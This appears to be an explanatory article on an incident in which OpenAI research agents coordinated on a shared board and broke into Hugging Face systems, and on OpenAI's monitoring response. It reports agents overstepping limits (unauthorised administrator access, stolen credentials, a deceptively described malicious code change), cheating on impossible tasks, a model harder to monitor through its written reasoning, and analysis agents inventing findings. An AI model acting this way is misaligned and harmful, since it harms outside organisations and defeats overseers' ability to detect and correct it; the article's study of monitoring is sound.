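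OpenAI is now expanding its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to shut down a test automatically if nobody answers.

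This means staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the run. An hour should be fast enough for a similar case, because the agents at Hugging Face took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the June alert had already arrived two weeks before the break-in. An extra warning would have helped only if somebody acted on it, so the rule on pausing may matter more than the better monitor. OpenAI also used what it learned from this incident to improve its reviews of past transcripts. If the current monitor benefited from the same work, its success on this case is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

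False alarms could make the pause rule hard to keep. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misconduct in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags about 0.1% of them to staff. Staff would get 1,000 false alerts a day, which would take 500 hours to clear at 30 minutes each. They would either pause a lot of harmless work or start dismissing alerts quickly.

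The monitors also depend on agents writing down what they are doing. In this incident the agents did so very openly, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board. But *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitoring written reasoning is substantially less effective on OpenAI's later model Astra than on Sol, because Astra can do more without writing its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has acknowledged that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing".

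### An unusual case

The incident shows that agents can form a community nobody planned, divide up work and attack an outside company together, but not how often this happens. The agents had a hacking assignment, many impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and days to keep trying. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and using tools it wasn't supposed to have. An agent that answers customers or posts on Moltbook faces few of these pressures.

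OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but about 1,200 used the main board. The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating, so it doesn't show that nine in ten agents elsewhere would join their peers in a crime.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real organisations during faulty tests. This makes it harder to blame the problem on a single strange model, but it doesn't show that other companies' agents would cooperate on the scale that OpenAI's did.

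The best test would run the same agents with two changes, made one at a time: turning on the production safeguards and removing the impossible tasks. Outside researchers can't do this with the research model because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to its files.

### A participant as investigator

One person working full-time would need about 65 years to read all 1,300 transcripts if they averaged two million tokens each. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model use cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, which is affordable after a major incident but far too expensive for checking every agent every day.

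Sol was therefore investigating a group that included copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

The researchers did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, which they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed cases that only follow-up work found. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check, and often buried the most important findings in them.

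Sol's habit of adopting the reviewed agent's perspective also caused a subtler problem. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's account didn't make clear that the agent was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

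The second reviewer treated the board as an authority, much as the attackers had. This looks like a correlated error, though the researchers didn't compare Sol with a reviewer from another developer. Sol may also have been misled because the transcripts were full of the attackers' justifications. In either case, asking another copy of the same model for a second opinion made the account less accurate.

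Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident, and argues that this casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to have models monitor models. The objection is partly right, since Sol's scans missed some misconduct and described some of it badly. But noticing that an agent is attacking somebody is much easier than reconstructing a week of events, and a monitor can alert a human in time even if it misunderstands why the agent is breaking into a server.

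Sol was more dependable on questions whose answers the researchers could check. They picked 100 messages at random and had Sol search the transcripts for the author of each one. It found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more. It is harder to verify whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans rests largely on Sol's reading of their motives, so it is less certain than the number of messages they sent.
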